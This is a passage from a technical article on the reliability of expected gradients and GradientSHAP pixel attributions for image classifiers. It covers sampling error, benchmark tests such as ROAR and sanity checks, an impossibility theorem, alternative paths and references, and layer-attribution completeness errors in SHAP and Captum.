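Some training methods do include blends, such as mixup, which averages pairs of photographs and trains the network to predict the same mixture of their labels. If a network learned this perfectly for a dog and a street, the probability of "dog" would be α, which is linear along the path. But the difference between the two logits would be ln(α/(1 − α)), which is not linear. It is 0 at the halfway point, 2.2 at α = 0.9 and 4.6 at α = 0.99.

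A completeness check can't detect strange behaviour in the middle of the path, because such behaviour only affects the split between pixels.

Geiger and colleagues raise this objection to expected gradients in medical imaging. A scan from the training data is realistic, but its anatomy is unrelated to the patient's, so the images along the path between the two show implausible anatomy. They think the problem is worst when the disease appears only as a subtle change in normal tissue. They also concede that the effect of unrealistic intermediate inputs on attributions is poorly understood. How much such inputs distort attributions for photographs is similarly uncertain.

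### Noise that is small in every pixel

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has an average square of σ² in each feature. Over 150,528 features, the squares add up to about 150,528σ², so the noise vector has a length of about

σ × √150,528 ≈ 388σ

The usual preprocessing shifts and scales the colour values to a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so a typical normalised image has a length of about 388. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about 194, half that of the image. Nearly every noise vector has a length between 193 and 195, because the variations in its many independent squared components average out.

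A σ of 0.5 is a normal setting for SmoothGrad. The range from black to white is about 4.4 in these units, so the 10% to 20% that Smilkov and colleagues recommend is a σ of 0.44 to 0.89. People still recognise the object at σ = 0.5 because the noise is small in each pixel and has no pattern. But the noisy points all lie at a distance from x of about half the norm of a typical image, so it is misleading to call them "a small neighbourhood of x".

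Nearly all of this distance is off the manifold. Even if photographs could vary in 1,000 independent directions around x, those directions would account for less than 1% of the noise's squared length. The noisy copies therefore show how the network's score changes in grainy images, but provide little information about nearby photographs. In GradientSHAP, the noise reaches its full length only at the input end of the line.

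Srinivas and colleagues suggest a reason why SmoothGrad maps nevertheless look cleaner. SmoothGrad computes the gradients of a smoothed model, and they argue that robust models, including smoothed ones, react less to changes off the manifold. If so, the maps look cleaner partly because of the smoothing.

### Sampling error with a recognisable shape

With 200 draws, the standard error is about a fourteenth of the spread between single draws. This may still be too large for pixels, whose attributions are tiny and whose gradients change sign from draw to draw. Also, even if all true attributions were 0 and the errors followed a bell curve, about 400 of the 150,528 values would lie more than three standard errors from 0. A colour scale that adjusts to the largest values would make these stand out.

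The errors needn't look like random specks either, because every draw multiplies the gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is itself a picture. Suppose the gradients are pure noise, equally strong in every pixel and unrelated to the baseline. The typical size of the error in pixel i is then proportional to

√((xᵢ − μᵢ)² + sᵢ²)

where μᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that pixel in the background data. With sᵢ = 1, this is 1 for a pixel of average brightness and 2.2 for one that is two standard deviations brighter. A white dog on an average grey lawn would show up clearly in a map of absolute values that contained no information about the network at all. With only five draws, as in Captum's default, outlines of individual baselines may be visible as well.

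Repeating the explanation with another random seed can reveal this. The user should keep the model, the input, the background data, the noise level and the number of draws the same, and compare the signed attributions. Absolute values would hide the problem, since both maps would show the white dog. If A is the standard deviation of the true attributions across the image and s is the typical standard deviation of a single draw, the correlation between the two signed maps should be about

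r = A² / (A² + s²/K)

For example, if s is 10 times A:

| Draws K | Correlation between two seeds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.67 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 |

The formula can also be used to estimate how many draws are needed. A user who finds a correlation of r = 0.67 between two runs with 200 draws can infer that s²/A² is about 100 and that a correlation of 0.95 would take about 1,900 draws. But a correlation near 1 rules out only sampling error, because gradients from flat stretches, double exposures and an unsuitable background affect both runs alike.

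### Would exact SHAP values be any better?

Some of these problems make expected gradients differ from interventional SHAP and would disappear if the SHAP values were calculated exactly. Others come from the interventional definition or from the pixels themselves.

| Problem | Makes expected gradients differ from interventional SHAP? | Remains with exact interventional SHAP? |
|---|---|---|
| Score curves or saturates between the photographs | yes | no |
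| Added noise | yes | no |
| Too few draws | yes | no |
| Dependence between pixels | no | yes |
| Unrealistic inputs | they differ in kind | yes |

The last row needs some arithmetic. Interventional SHAP's hybrid inputs are mosaics of the two photographs rather than double exposures. If half of the features come from each photograph, every feature of the mosaic differs from the double exposure by half the difference between the photographs. Two unrelated normalised photographs are about √2 × 388 ≈ 549 apart, so the mosaic is about 274 from the double exposure. Noise with σ = 0.5 would move the double exposure less than that. The displacement also looks like noise, because its sign varies at random between neighbouring pixels. Exact interventional SHAP values would therefore rest on inputs at least as strange as those of expected gradients.

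Conditional SHAP avoids the mosaics, given a model that can fill in missing pixels realistically. But it splits credit among neighbouring pixels, as it does between the twin features. If the nine pixels of a 3 × 3 block are always equal and the network reads only one of them, each gets a ninth of the credit, whichever one the network reads.

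## What do tests on image models show?

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a pixel in a trained image network. Exact Shapley values can't settle it, because they take too long to compute and depend on a disputed definition of what it means for a pixel to be absent. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They delete the pixels with the highest attributions, compare the attribution map with the outline of the object, replace the network's weights with random numbers, or plant a cue that the network will almost certainly use.

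The best-known of these tests include integrated gradients but not expected gradients, so their results carry over only in part.

### Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

Erion and colleagues, in their synthetic benchmark, and Sturmfels and colleagues, in their comparison of baselines, removed features in order of attribution and recorded how the score changed. But a photograph with thousands of its pixels greyed out is very unlike the images the model was trained on, so the score may fall because the image is strange and not because it has lost important information.

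In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the photographs, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

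Their remedy is a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels of each image, for example the top 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. The lower it is, the better the attributions.

On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random at identifying important pixels. Averaging 15 noisy maps, as SmoothGrad does, gave worse results than using a single map, but squaring each noisy map before averaging did far better than random. GradientSHAP averages signed values, as the standard SmoothGrad that did badly does.

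Smaller tests point the same way. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when integrated gradients or DeepSHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy held up until 70% of them were gone. *GANMEX* (2020) tested expected gradients itself, using a version of ROAR for pairs of classes. Baselines from a generative network or from the nearest sample beat both expected gradients and an all-zero baseline.

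However, ROAR evaluates a retrained network rather than the one the attributions explain. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so the retrained network can often do without the pixels the original used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both points.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the network. A simplified version of the paper's counterexample has two random pixels and a label that always equals the first. Suppose a badly trained network relies on the second pixel. A correct map marks that pixel, but deleting it doesn't lower a retrained network's accuracy, so the map gets the worst possible score. A rule that marks the first pixel for every network gets the best possible score, even though its maps contain no information about the network.

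They also found that ROAR favours compact shapes. On photographs of birds, they deleted either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, and then retrained:

| Share of the image deleted | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, one random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neither choice uses any information about the network, yet the rectangle scores much better. Blurring an attribution map also makes the deleted areas more compact. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant meant to remove other distortions.

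This bias favors smoother maps over the grainy ones that gradient methods produce. It doesn't explain why integrated gradients only did as well as random pixels in Hooker and colleagues' test, since random pixels are at least as scattered. The redundancy of photographs is a more likely explanation.

### Comparing maps with object outlines

Another kind of test checks whether high attributions fall inside outlines that people have drawn around the relevant object in each image. Cedro and Chlebus ran this kind of test on GradientSHAP and four other methods in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026).

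Cedro and Chlebus tested nine convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ranging from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to a vision transformer with 302.8 million. Each network learned three yes-or-no tasks on greyscale images: COVID infection in chest X-rays, photographs of pets, and collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. They trained every network with three random seeds and explained its predictions on 200 test images per seed.

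Their first metric, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels in the outline. A random ranking should therefore score about the fraction of the image inside the outline. The table gives the reported scores averaged over the 11 networks. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Feature permutation swaps square patches between images and measures how much worse the network performs.

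| Method | COVID | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking (outline's share of the image) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.024 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| Plain gradient | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.023 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.016 |
| Feature permutation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.015 |

GradientSHAP does slightly better than a random ranking on all three tasks. Its score is within 0.004 of the integrated gradients score for every network and task, so on this metric the random baselines and noise made almost no difference. The plain gradient does clearly better than GradientSHAP on the COVID images and about equally well on the others.

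Some of the results favour GradientSHAP. On the pneumothorax images, where the outlines cover only 1.4% of the image on average, it scores higher than Grad-CAM and feature permutation. It also scores higher than Grad-CAM on both vision transformers in all three tasks, though Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks and Cedro and Chlebus had to adapt it. But a score of 0.024 still means that about 98% of the highest-ranked pixels lie outside the outline.

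The second metric, dual-polarity precision, also uses the signs of the attributions. It is the average of two shares:

1. the share of all positive attribution that lies inside the outline
2. the share of all negative attribution that lies outside it

Random attributions score 0.5, and GradientSHAP scored between 0.495 and 0.503 for every network and task. However, a map that finds the object but mixes positive and negative attributions there can also score 0.5, so these scores don't show that GradientSHAP failed completely. If 90% of the positive attribution and 90% of the negative attribution lie inside the outline, the metric averages 0.9 (the positive share inside) and 0.1 (the negative share outside), which gives 0.5. This could easily happen, since gradients often change sign from pixel to pixel. The rank accuracies are better evidence that the maps are weakly localised.

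Larger networks didn't have consistently better maps. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests comparing networks of different sizes within the three families, across all methods, tasks and metrics. They found no significant difference in 48 tests. The largest network did best in 11, and a smaller one did at least as well in the other 31. The differences were mostly negligible or small. For GradientSHAP on the pet photographs, the larger transformer scored 0.325, the smaller one 0.348, and a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters 0.345.

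An outline marks where a person would look, but a network may use other parts of the image. If it recognises boats by the water around them, the correct attribution map highlights the water and scores badly. This could explain the pneumothorax results, where the networks ranked a random positive image above a random negative one 77% to 87% of the time, although their maps hardly overlapped with the outlines. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues outside the annotated regions. But inaccurate maps would produce the same scores, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

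### Replacing the weights with random numbers

An explanation of a trained network should change if the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3. They randomized its weights progressively from the output towards the input and compared the saliency maps before and after.

The plain gradient changed when the network's layers were randomised, as it should. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. A bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But when the signs were kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were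 random.

They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Handwritten digits were still clearly visible in the integrated gradients maps for these networks.

Adebayo and colleagues trace this to the multiplication by the input, whose structure dominates that of the gradient. For example, suppose that 80% of an image is black and the baseline is black too, so those pixels get an attribution of 0 whatever the network does. If two maps have unrelated random values on the other 20%, the rank correlation between their absolute values is still 0.98, while the signed correlation is 0. The varying baselines of expected gradients remove many of the exact zeros but still leave some of the image's structure in the map.

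This similarity isn't necessarily an error for a method that divides a difference in score, though, because the exact zeros are correct for any network, trained or not. Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can resemble the image. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that applies one small filter across the image, followed by a ReLU, and adds up the results. Its gradient is constant over uniform areas and changes at edges, because the edges switch some of the ReLUs on or off. The map is correct for that network, even though it looks like the output of an edge detector.

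The test is better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones, because a method that produced pure noise would pass it perfectly. This matters for GradientSHAP, which Cedro and Chlebus put through a similar test on the pet photographs. They randomised ten layers and measured how much the maps changed as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. GradientSHAP's maps changed more than those of integrated gradients in all eight networks, for example 0.77 against 0.69 for ResNet-18 and 0.93 against 0.80 for the smaller transformer.

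Sampling error could account for part of this lead. If two runs on the same network correlate at 0.67, as in the earlier example with 200 draws, sampling error would raise a result of 0.69 to about 0.79. Ruling this out would require running GradientSHAP twice on the unchanged network and comparing those maps as well.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can also add a mark to the images that reveals the label, so that they know in advance which pixels should matter. Expected gradients passed this test when Sturmfels and colleagues used a grey corner as the mark on their digits.

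A cue like this is easy to find because it is strong, compact and always in the same place. A method that finds it may still fail on the scattered, redundant evidence in ordinary photographs. The test also specifies only where the cue is, not how the credit should be divided among its pixels.

Even in artificial data, a model can use features that contain no information about the label on their own. For example, let x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where z determines the label and η is noise. Although x₂ alone contains no information about the label, the model x₁ − x₂ uses it to remove the noise and recover z exactly, so an attribution of 0 for x₂ would usually be wrong.

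This affects the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. The data has 16 features, 4 of them informative, and all 16 share a common noise term. They fitted a linear model and deleted the 12 uninformative features first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until they started deleting the informative features. They conclude that only the second result is right. But a least-squares model generally gives the 12 uninformative features nonzero coefficients, because they help it cancel the noise. The original model therefore did get worse without them, and the test without retraining measured that loss. ROAR instead measured the information left in the data.

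### A theorem about guessing

Better tests alone can't solve the problem, because attributions may not contain the information users want. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for a common use, predicting how the score would change if one feature changed slightly and the others stayed the same.

Suppose an analyst uses the attribution of a feature to decide whether raising that feature would raise or lower the score. Any decision rule has two success rates, one for models where the score rises and one for models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case for each and prove that the two rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already achieves this, with 1/2 and 1/2. The theorem has three conditions:

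1. The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
2. Some baselines lie outside the range of feature values that the question is about.
3. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with different, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are.

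Expected gradients without noise meets the first condition. It is complete, and when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives feature i the attribution fᵢ(xᵢ) − E fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Bilodeau and colleagues define integrated gradients with a distribution of baselines, which makes their formula identical to expected gradients.

The idea of the proof fits into an example with one feature. The input is x = 2, and the baselines are 0 and 4 with equal probability. Let f have these values, with straight lines between them:

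| x | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Mirror image of f | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Both functions equal 2 at x = 2 and average 1 over the baselines, so completeness gives both an attribution of 2 − 1 = 1, although one is rising at x = 2 and the other is falling. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the score. The attribution can also change when the function near x = 2 does not. Raising f from 1 to 3 at the two baselines, while leaving it the same between 1.5 and 2.5, changes the attribution to −1.

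Adding noise to the input breaks exact completeness, so the theorem doesn't directly cover GradientSHAP with noise. The example still applies to it, because the noise is symmetric and the two functions are mirror images around x = 2. Exact SHAP values have the same limitation, since they are also complete and linear.

The theorem concerns what users can infer from complete and linear methods. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a proof that no method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once, which is a different claim, since the theorem allows that complete and linear methods exist. The theorem also goes further than Han and colleagues' result that every explanation fails in some neighbourhood, because the failure it describes occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

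The theorem concerns worst-case functions, which ordinary training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five tables of data and three sets of small images, including CIFAR-10. They raised and lowered one feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict which direction increased the output and whether the feature had an unusually large effect.

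Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. On the tables, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but on the images every method was close to guessing. These results are relevant to expected gradients but don't test it directly, because the experiments used integrated gradients with single fixed baselines. Single pixels are also a hard case. Smaller changes to them sometimes made no difference to the output at the computer's precision. The attributions might better predict the effect of changing whole regions.

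The theorem doesn't rule out several uses of attributions and gradients. An attribution still correctly divides the difference between the input's score and the average background score among the features, if that is what the user wants to know. If the model is linear and the background mean is known, the user can recover from the attributions the coefficient of every feature that differs from its mean. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't apply if the user has good reason to believe that the model comes from a much simpler class.

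For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. According to their formula, five random trials detect such an effect at least 92% of the time and never give a false positive. If several features can change at once, the number of trials grows quickly, to roughly 20,000 for ten pixels. For images, this approach therefore works best when the user can name a few regions to test.

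## Can another path, reference image or layer repair the method?

Expected gradients blends the input with unrelated photographs along a straight line and divides the score among single pixels. Researchers have tried to improve each of these choices. Some let the path bend, others generate a reference image that matches the input, and SHAP's own examples divide the score among a hidden layer's activations instead of the pixels. Most of these changes were first made to integrated gradients, but they also apply to expected gradients because it averages integrated gradients over baselines.

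### Moving the pixels with small gradients first

Gradients can be large on a stretch of the path where the score hardly changes. One would hope that they cancel out over the whole path, but Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), show a photograph of a house finch for which they point in similar directions from step to step and so add up. Their method, Guided IG, lets the model determine the path:

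1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that haven't yet reached their value in the input, pick those with the smallest absolute partial derivatives (in practice the lowest 10%).
3. Move only these pixels towards the input, and record gradient times movement for each.
4. Repeat until the image equals the input.

In the earlier example min(1, 3x₁ + x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (3/4, 1/4) and the Shapley value is (1/2, 1/2). The gradient at the baseline is (3, 1), so Guided IG moves x₂ first and keeps moving it until x₂ = 1. By then the score has reached 1, so moving x₁ changes nothing and the attributions are (0, 1). Guided IG here follows only one of the two edge routes that the Shapley value averages, and its result is further from the Shapley value than that of integrated gradients.

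A variant of Guided IG keeps the path close to the straight line by splitting the line at evenly spaced anchors and running Guided IG on each segment. With one anchor, the attributions in the example are (1/2, 1/2), which match the Shapley values by coincidence. With two anchors they are (2/3, 1/3), and with three they are (3/4, 1/4).

Guided IG keeps completeness, because it still adds up gradient times movement from x′ to x. A feature that the model ignores gets 0, and two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove a version of symmetry. They leave open whether the method is additive, but the example shows that it isn't. If we add a second model, 3x₂, which gets (0, 3) on its own, an additive method would give the sum of the two models (0, 4). But the sum has the gradient (3, 4) at the baseline, so x₁ now moves first, and Guided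 IG gives (1, 3).

The attributions also depend on the units. Recording x₁ in units six times smaller makes its value in the input 6 and its slope 1/2, so x₁ moves first and the original model's attributions change from (0, 1) to (1, 0). This is mainly a problem for tabular data, since pixels share a common scale.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the maps with human annotations. Their score is the probability that a random pixel inside the annotated area ranks above a random pixel outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

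| Images, network and baseline | Integrated gradients | Guided IG | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception, black | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| ImageNet, Inception, two random baselines | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.704 |
| ImageNet, Inception, black, with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
| Retina scans, black | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

With a black baseline, Guided IG's gain on ImageNet is 0.057. The gain shrinks to 0.033 with two random baselines and to 0.003 with SmoothGrad, unless one adds anchors. Kapishnikov and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad and Guided IG remove the same noise. GradientSHAP already uses random baselines and optional noise, so Guided IG would probably improve it less than it improves plain integrated gradients. On the retina scans, Guided IG without anchors did worse than an edge detector, which scored 0.643.

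In an independent comparison by Geiger and colleagues, Guided IG did no better than integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The two methods' average scores were identical to every printed digit on all three medical datasets and all three measures. That is odd for two different paths, and may reflect the settings they used. Guided IG needs about as many gradients as integrated gradients, but it takes longer in practice because each step depends on the one before, so a computer can't calculate the steps for one image in parallel.

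### A path through the model's predictions

FRInGe, a 2026 method by Martino and Tschiatschek, replaces both the reference image and the straight-line path. Its reference is the prediction that gives each of the C classes probability 1/C.

The path to this reference is a curve between two predictions. The probabilities in a prediction sum to 1, so their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. FRInGe connects the prediction for x to the prediction with equal probabilities by the shortest arc on this sphere and places evenly spaced waypoints along it. For example, the point halfway between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5) is (0.82, 0.18), whereas their plain average is (0.745, 0.255).

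FRInGe then builds a path of images, starting from x and changing the image to move the prediction towards each waypoint in turn. The direction of each change depends on the Fisher metric, which measures how much the prediction changes when the image changes in a given direction. FRInGe keeps the steps short by limiting how much each one can change the prediction and the pixels. Finally, it multiplies the gradient of the target logit by the pixel changes at each step, adds up the results, and reverses the sign because the path started at x.

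The approach also includes a penalty on rough images and rough changes. Without it, a network's prediction can become less certain while the image looks the same to a person, as with adversarial examples (images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them). Martino and Tschiatschek show such a path for ResNet-18, and its attribution map is full of specks.

FRInGe was tested on six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The insertion score in this table measures how fast the model's confidence rises as the original pixels are restored to a blurred image in order of attribution. The deletion score measures how fast confidence falls as pixels in the original image are blurred in that order. The magnitude score also reflects whether the size of the attributions matches the changes in confidence.

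| Score | Network | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Blur IG | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.443 | 0.488 | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.735 | 0.761 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.415 | 0.477 | 0.563 | 0.492 |
| | Inception-v3 | 0.647 | 0.690 | 0.758 | 0.709 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-18 | 0.178 | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.130 |
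| | Inception-v3 | 0.271 | 0.206 | 0.174 | 0.240 |

FRInGe had the best average magnitude score for insertion on five of the six networks, against ten other methods, including expected gradients. Blur IG, from *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, 2020), scored best on the ordinary insertion and deletion tests. Its path gradually sharpens a blurred copy of the input, so it needs no baseline colour, although the blurriest copy still serves as a reference. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that a test that blurs pixels may favour a method that also blurs them.

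FRInGe's gains come partly from its smoothness penalties, as well as its geometry. When Martino and Tschiatschek removed the penalties but kept the Fisher metric, the magnitude and insertion scores fell on all six networks. Smoother maps tend to do better in tests that delete pixels, regardless of what they reveal about the model.

A linear model shows how much the meaning of an attribution changes. In a two-class network with logits 3x₁ − x₂ and 0, the first logit is 5 at the input (2, 1). Without its smoothness penalties, FRInGe moves this input straight against the gradient (3, −1) until both logits are 0, at (0.5, 1.5). Its attributions are (4.5, 0.5), proportional to the squared coefficients, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (6, −1). Both pairs add up to 5, but FRInGe gives x₂ a positive attribution. It moves every feature in the direction that lowers the score,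 so in a model like this no feature can count as evidence against the class.

In deep networks the path may also stop short of its target, a prediction that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability. Without the limit on pixel changes, the predictions for the final ResNet-50 images were on average as far from this target as an even split over 88 classes. The limit tends to increase this distance. Completeness still applies to the image the path reaches, but only if the steps are small enough. The attributions missed the actual difference in logit by 42% on average for ResNet-50 and by about 1% for ResNet-18.

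FRInGe is also slow, taking 44 to 319 seconds per image on an H100, a fast data-centre GPU. That is 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps. FRInGe-B, a version that needs less compute, distinguishes only the target class from all the others. It beat the full method on ordinary insertion and deletion for five of the six networks.

FRInGe derives its path from the model, and nothing forces the images along it to look like photographs. Manifold Integrated Gradients (2024) addresses the double exposures by training a generative model on the data and integrating along the shortest curves on the manifold it learns. The explanation then depends on a second network. If that network can't reproduce x exactly, the curve ends at a slightly different image, and the attributions sum to the difference in score for that image instead of x. Geodesic Integrated Gradients (2025) also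 follows shortest curves, but it works in input space and measures length using the classifier's gradients, so its paths avoid steep regions rather than unrealistic images. In Martino and Tschiatschek's tests, it had worse magnitude scores than FRInGe on every network, but a better deletion score on Inception-v3 (0.216 against 0.240).

### A healthy version of the same scan

Geiger and colleagues keep the straight path but replace the reference image. For a scan that shows a disease, they generate a counterfactual, a version of the same scan without the disease. The counterfactual must have a neutral score for the disease, be realistic, and stay close to the original.

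One of the two generators tested, a variational autoencoder, compresses the scan into a short code and changes the code until the classifier labels the decoded scan healthy. The other, a diffusion model, adds noise to the scan and then removes it, guided to produce a healthy scan without using the classifier.

Using a healthy version of the patient's own scan as the reference makes the path more realistic because the two images agree almost everywhere. Halfway along the path, the ribs are unchanged and the diseased area is half as pronounced, which may well occur in a real patient, whereas an equal blend of two patients' scans has two overlapping sets of ribs. If the disease has shifted an organ, though, the blend with the healthy version still contains two faint copies of it.

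The reference also doesn't accidentally resemble the disease. Manometry records pressure in the oesophagus, and some disorders show up as missing pressure. A zero baseline has the same low values in those areas, so the multiplier xᵢ − x′ᵢ removes the attribution where the disease is.

Errors of the generator enter the explanation in two ways. A wrong value in pixel i changes the multiplier, and it also shifts the points where the method takes its gradients. Geiger and colleagues bound the combined effect. If δ is the distance between the generated reference and a perfect one, the attributions differ by at most

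(L/2 × ‖x − x*‖ + G) × δ

where x* is the perfect reference, G is the largest partial derivative and L limits how fast the gradient can change. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at the kinks, so no finite L exists and the bound doesn't strictly apply. It is also only a worst case, so a closer reference needn't give a smaller error.

With a linear classifier the gradient is constant, so the attributions vary only with the multiplier, which is the scan minus the reference. Suppose the score is x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ is a pixel in the diseased area and x₂ is a pixel in healthy tissue, and the scan is (5, 3). The perfect reference, (2, 3), gives attributions of (3, 0). If the generator also darkens the healthy pixel to 2.6, the attributions are (3, 0.2). If it removes only part of the disease, leaving x₁ at 3, they are (2, 0).

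Geiger and colleagues measured how much of the attribution falls outside the annotated disease. Lower is better.

| Reference | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 50 training scans (expected gradients) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training scans | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
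| 50 healthy versions, diffusion model | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Scan minus healthy version, autoencoder, no gradients | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Using healthy patients as the background hardly helps, so the benefit comes from matching the reference to the patient. Averaging over 50 generated versions is barely better than using one. The generator's changes alone are far less focused than the attributions (last row), so the generator doesn't account for the whole result. Even the best chest X-ray result places 85% of the attribution outside the annotation.

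However, a reference that agrees with the input almost everywhere leaves almost every feature with zero attribution, even those the model relies on. Suppose a classifier adds 1 point for a lesion and 2 points for a marker that one hospital prints on its scans. If a scan has both and the generator removes only the lesion, the lesion gets 1 point and the marker gets 0, so the explanation omits the classifier's reliance on the marker. With expected gradients and a background in which half of the scans have the marker, the marker gets 1 point. Users can catch this problem by running the classifier on the generated scan, which should get a neutral score but here would still get 2 points.

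Overlap with the annotations can't reveal such a shortcut. Geiger and colleagues took the zero-baseline map, erased everything outside the annotated area, and then deleted pixels from the scans in the order given by this map. This should quickly lower the confidence of a classifier that relies only on the disease, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. They can't tell whether the classifiers used other parts of the scans or whether the deletions distorted the images too much. If the classifiers did use other parts, a map that leaves those parts out would score better on overlap but be less accurate.

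### Explaining a hidden layer

SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* attributes the score to the values entering a hidden layer of VGG16, a convolutional network, on the grounds that a higher layer is closer to the output and therefore easier to explain. It uses 50 ImageNet images as the background and 200 draws, first without noise and then with a smoothing of 0.5. The chosen layer, number 7 in PyTorch's list, is only the fourth of VGG16's 16 layers with weights, so 13 of them still lie between the explained values and the score.

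When we explain a layer, the straight line can run between the images x and x′ or between their layer values. SHAP's Keras version of the example first computes the layer values for all the images and then treats them as the inputs, so the line runs between layer values. This is ordinary expected gradients for the part of the network above that layer, and completeness holds.

Captum's function for layers blends the images in pixel space. It computes the gradient with respect to the layer at the blended image and multiplies it by the difference between the layer values of x and x′. This breaks completeness, because the layer values don't move in a straight line when the pixels do. Write zⱼ(α) for the value of unit j in the layer at position α on the pixel line, and h for the part of the network above the layer. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate

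Σⱼ ∂h/∂zⱼ × dzⱼ/dα

and the integral of this sum is f(x) − f(x′). Captum replaces the speed dzⱼ/dα with zⱼ(1) − zⱼ(0), its average over the line. The two agree everywhere only if each unit moves at a constant speed, which a unit behind a ReLU generally doesn't.

SHAP's PyTorch code also blends the images in pixel space. In at least one release, it then multiplies the gradient by the layer value at the blended image, without subtracting anything. A network with one hidden unit shows the effect. Let z = x² and h(z) = z², so that f(x) = x⁴, with input 1 and baseline 0. The score rises by 1, so completeness requires the single unit's attribution to be 1.

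| Code | Where the line runs | Multiplier | Average product | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, Keras example | layer | z(1) − z(0) = 1 | average of 2z for z from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Captum | pixels | z(1) − z(0) = 1 | average of 2α² | 0.67 |
| SHAP, PyTorch | pixels | z(α) = α² | average of 2α⁴ | 0.4 |

More draws don't close these gaps. SHAP's reference page still says that the attributions sum to the difference between the current and expected output, and Captum's description assumes the same for layers. Captum's convergence delta would at least reveal the problem, since its average here would approach −0.33 instead of 0.

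The missing subtraction causes an error even when the input and baseline are identical. With x = x′ = 1, the attribution should be 0, but the product is 1 × 2 = 2. This happens in the VGG16 example because the two photographs being explained are also among the 50 background images, so about 4 of the 200 draws compare a photograph with itself.

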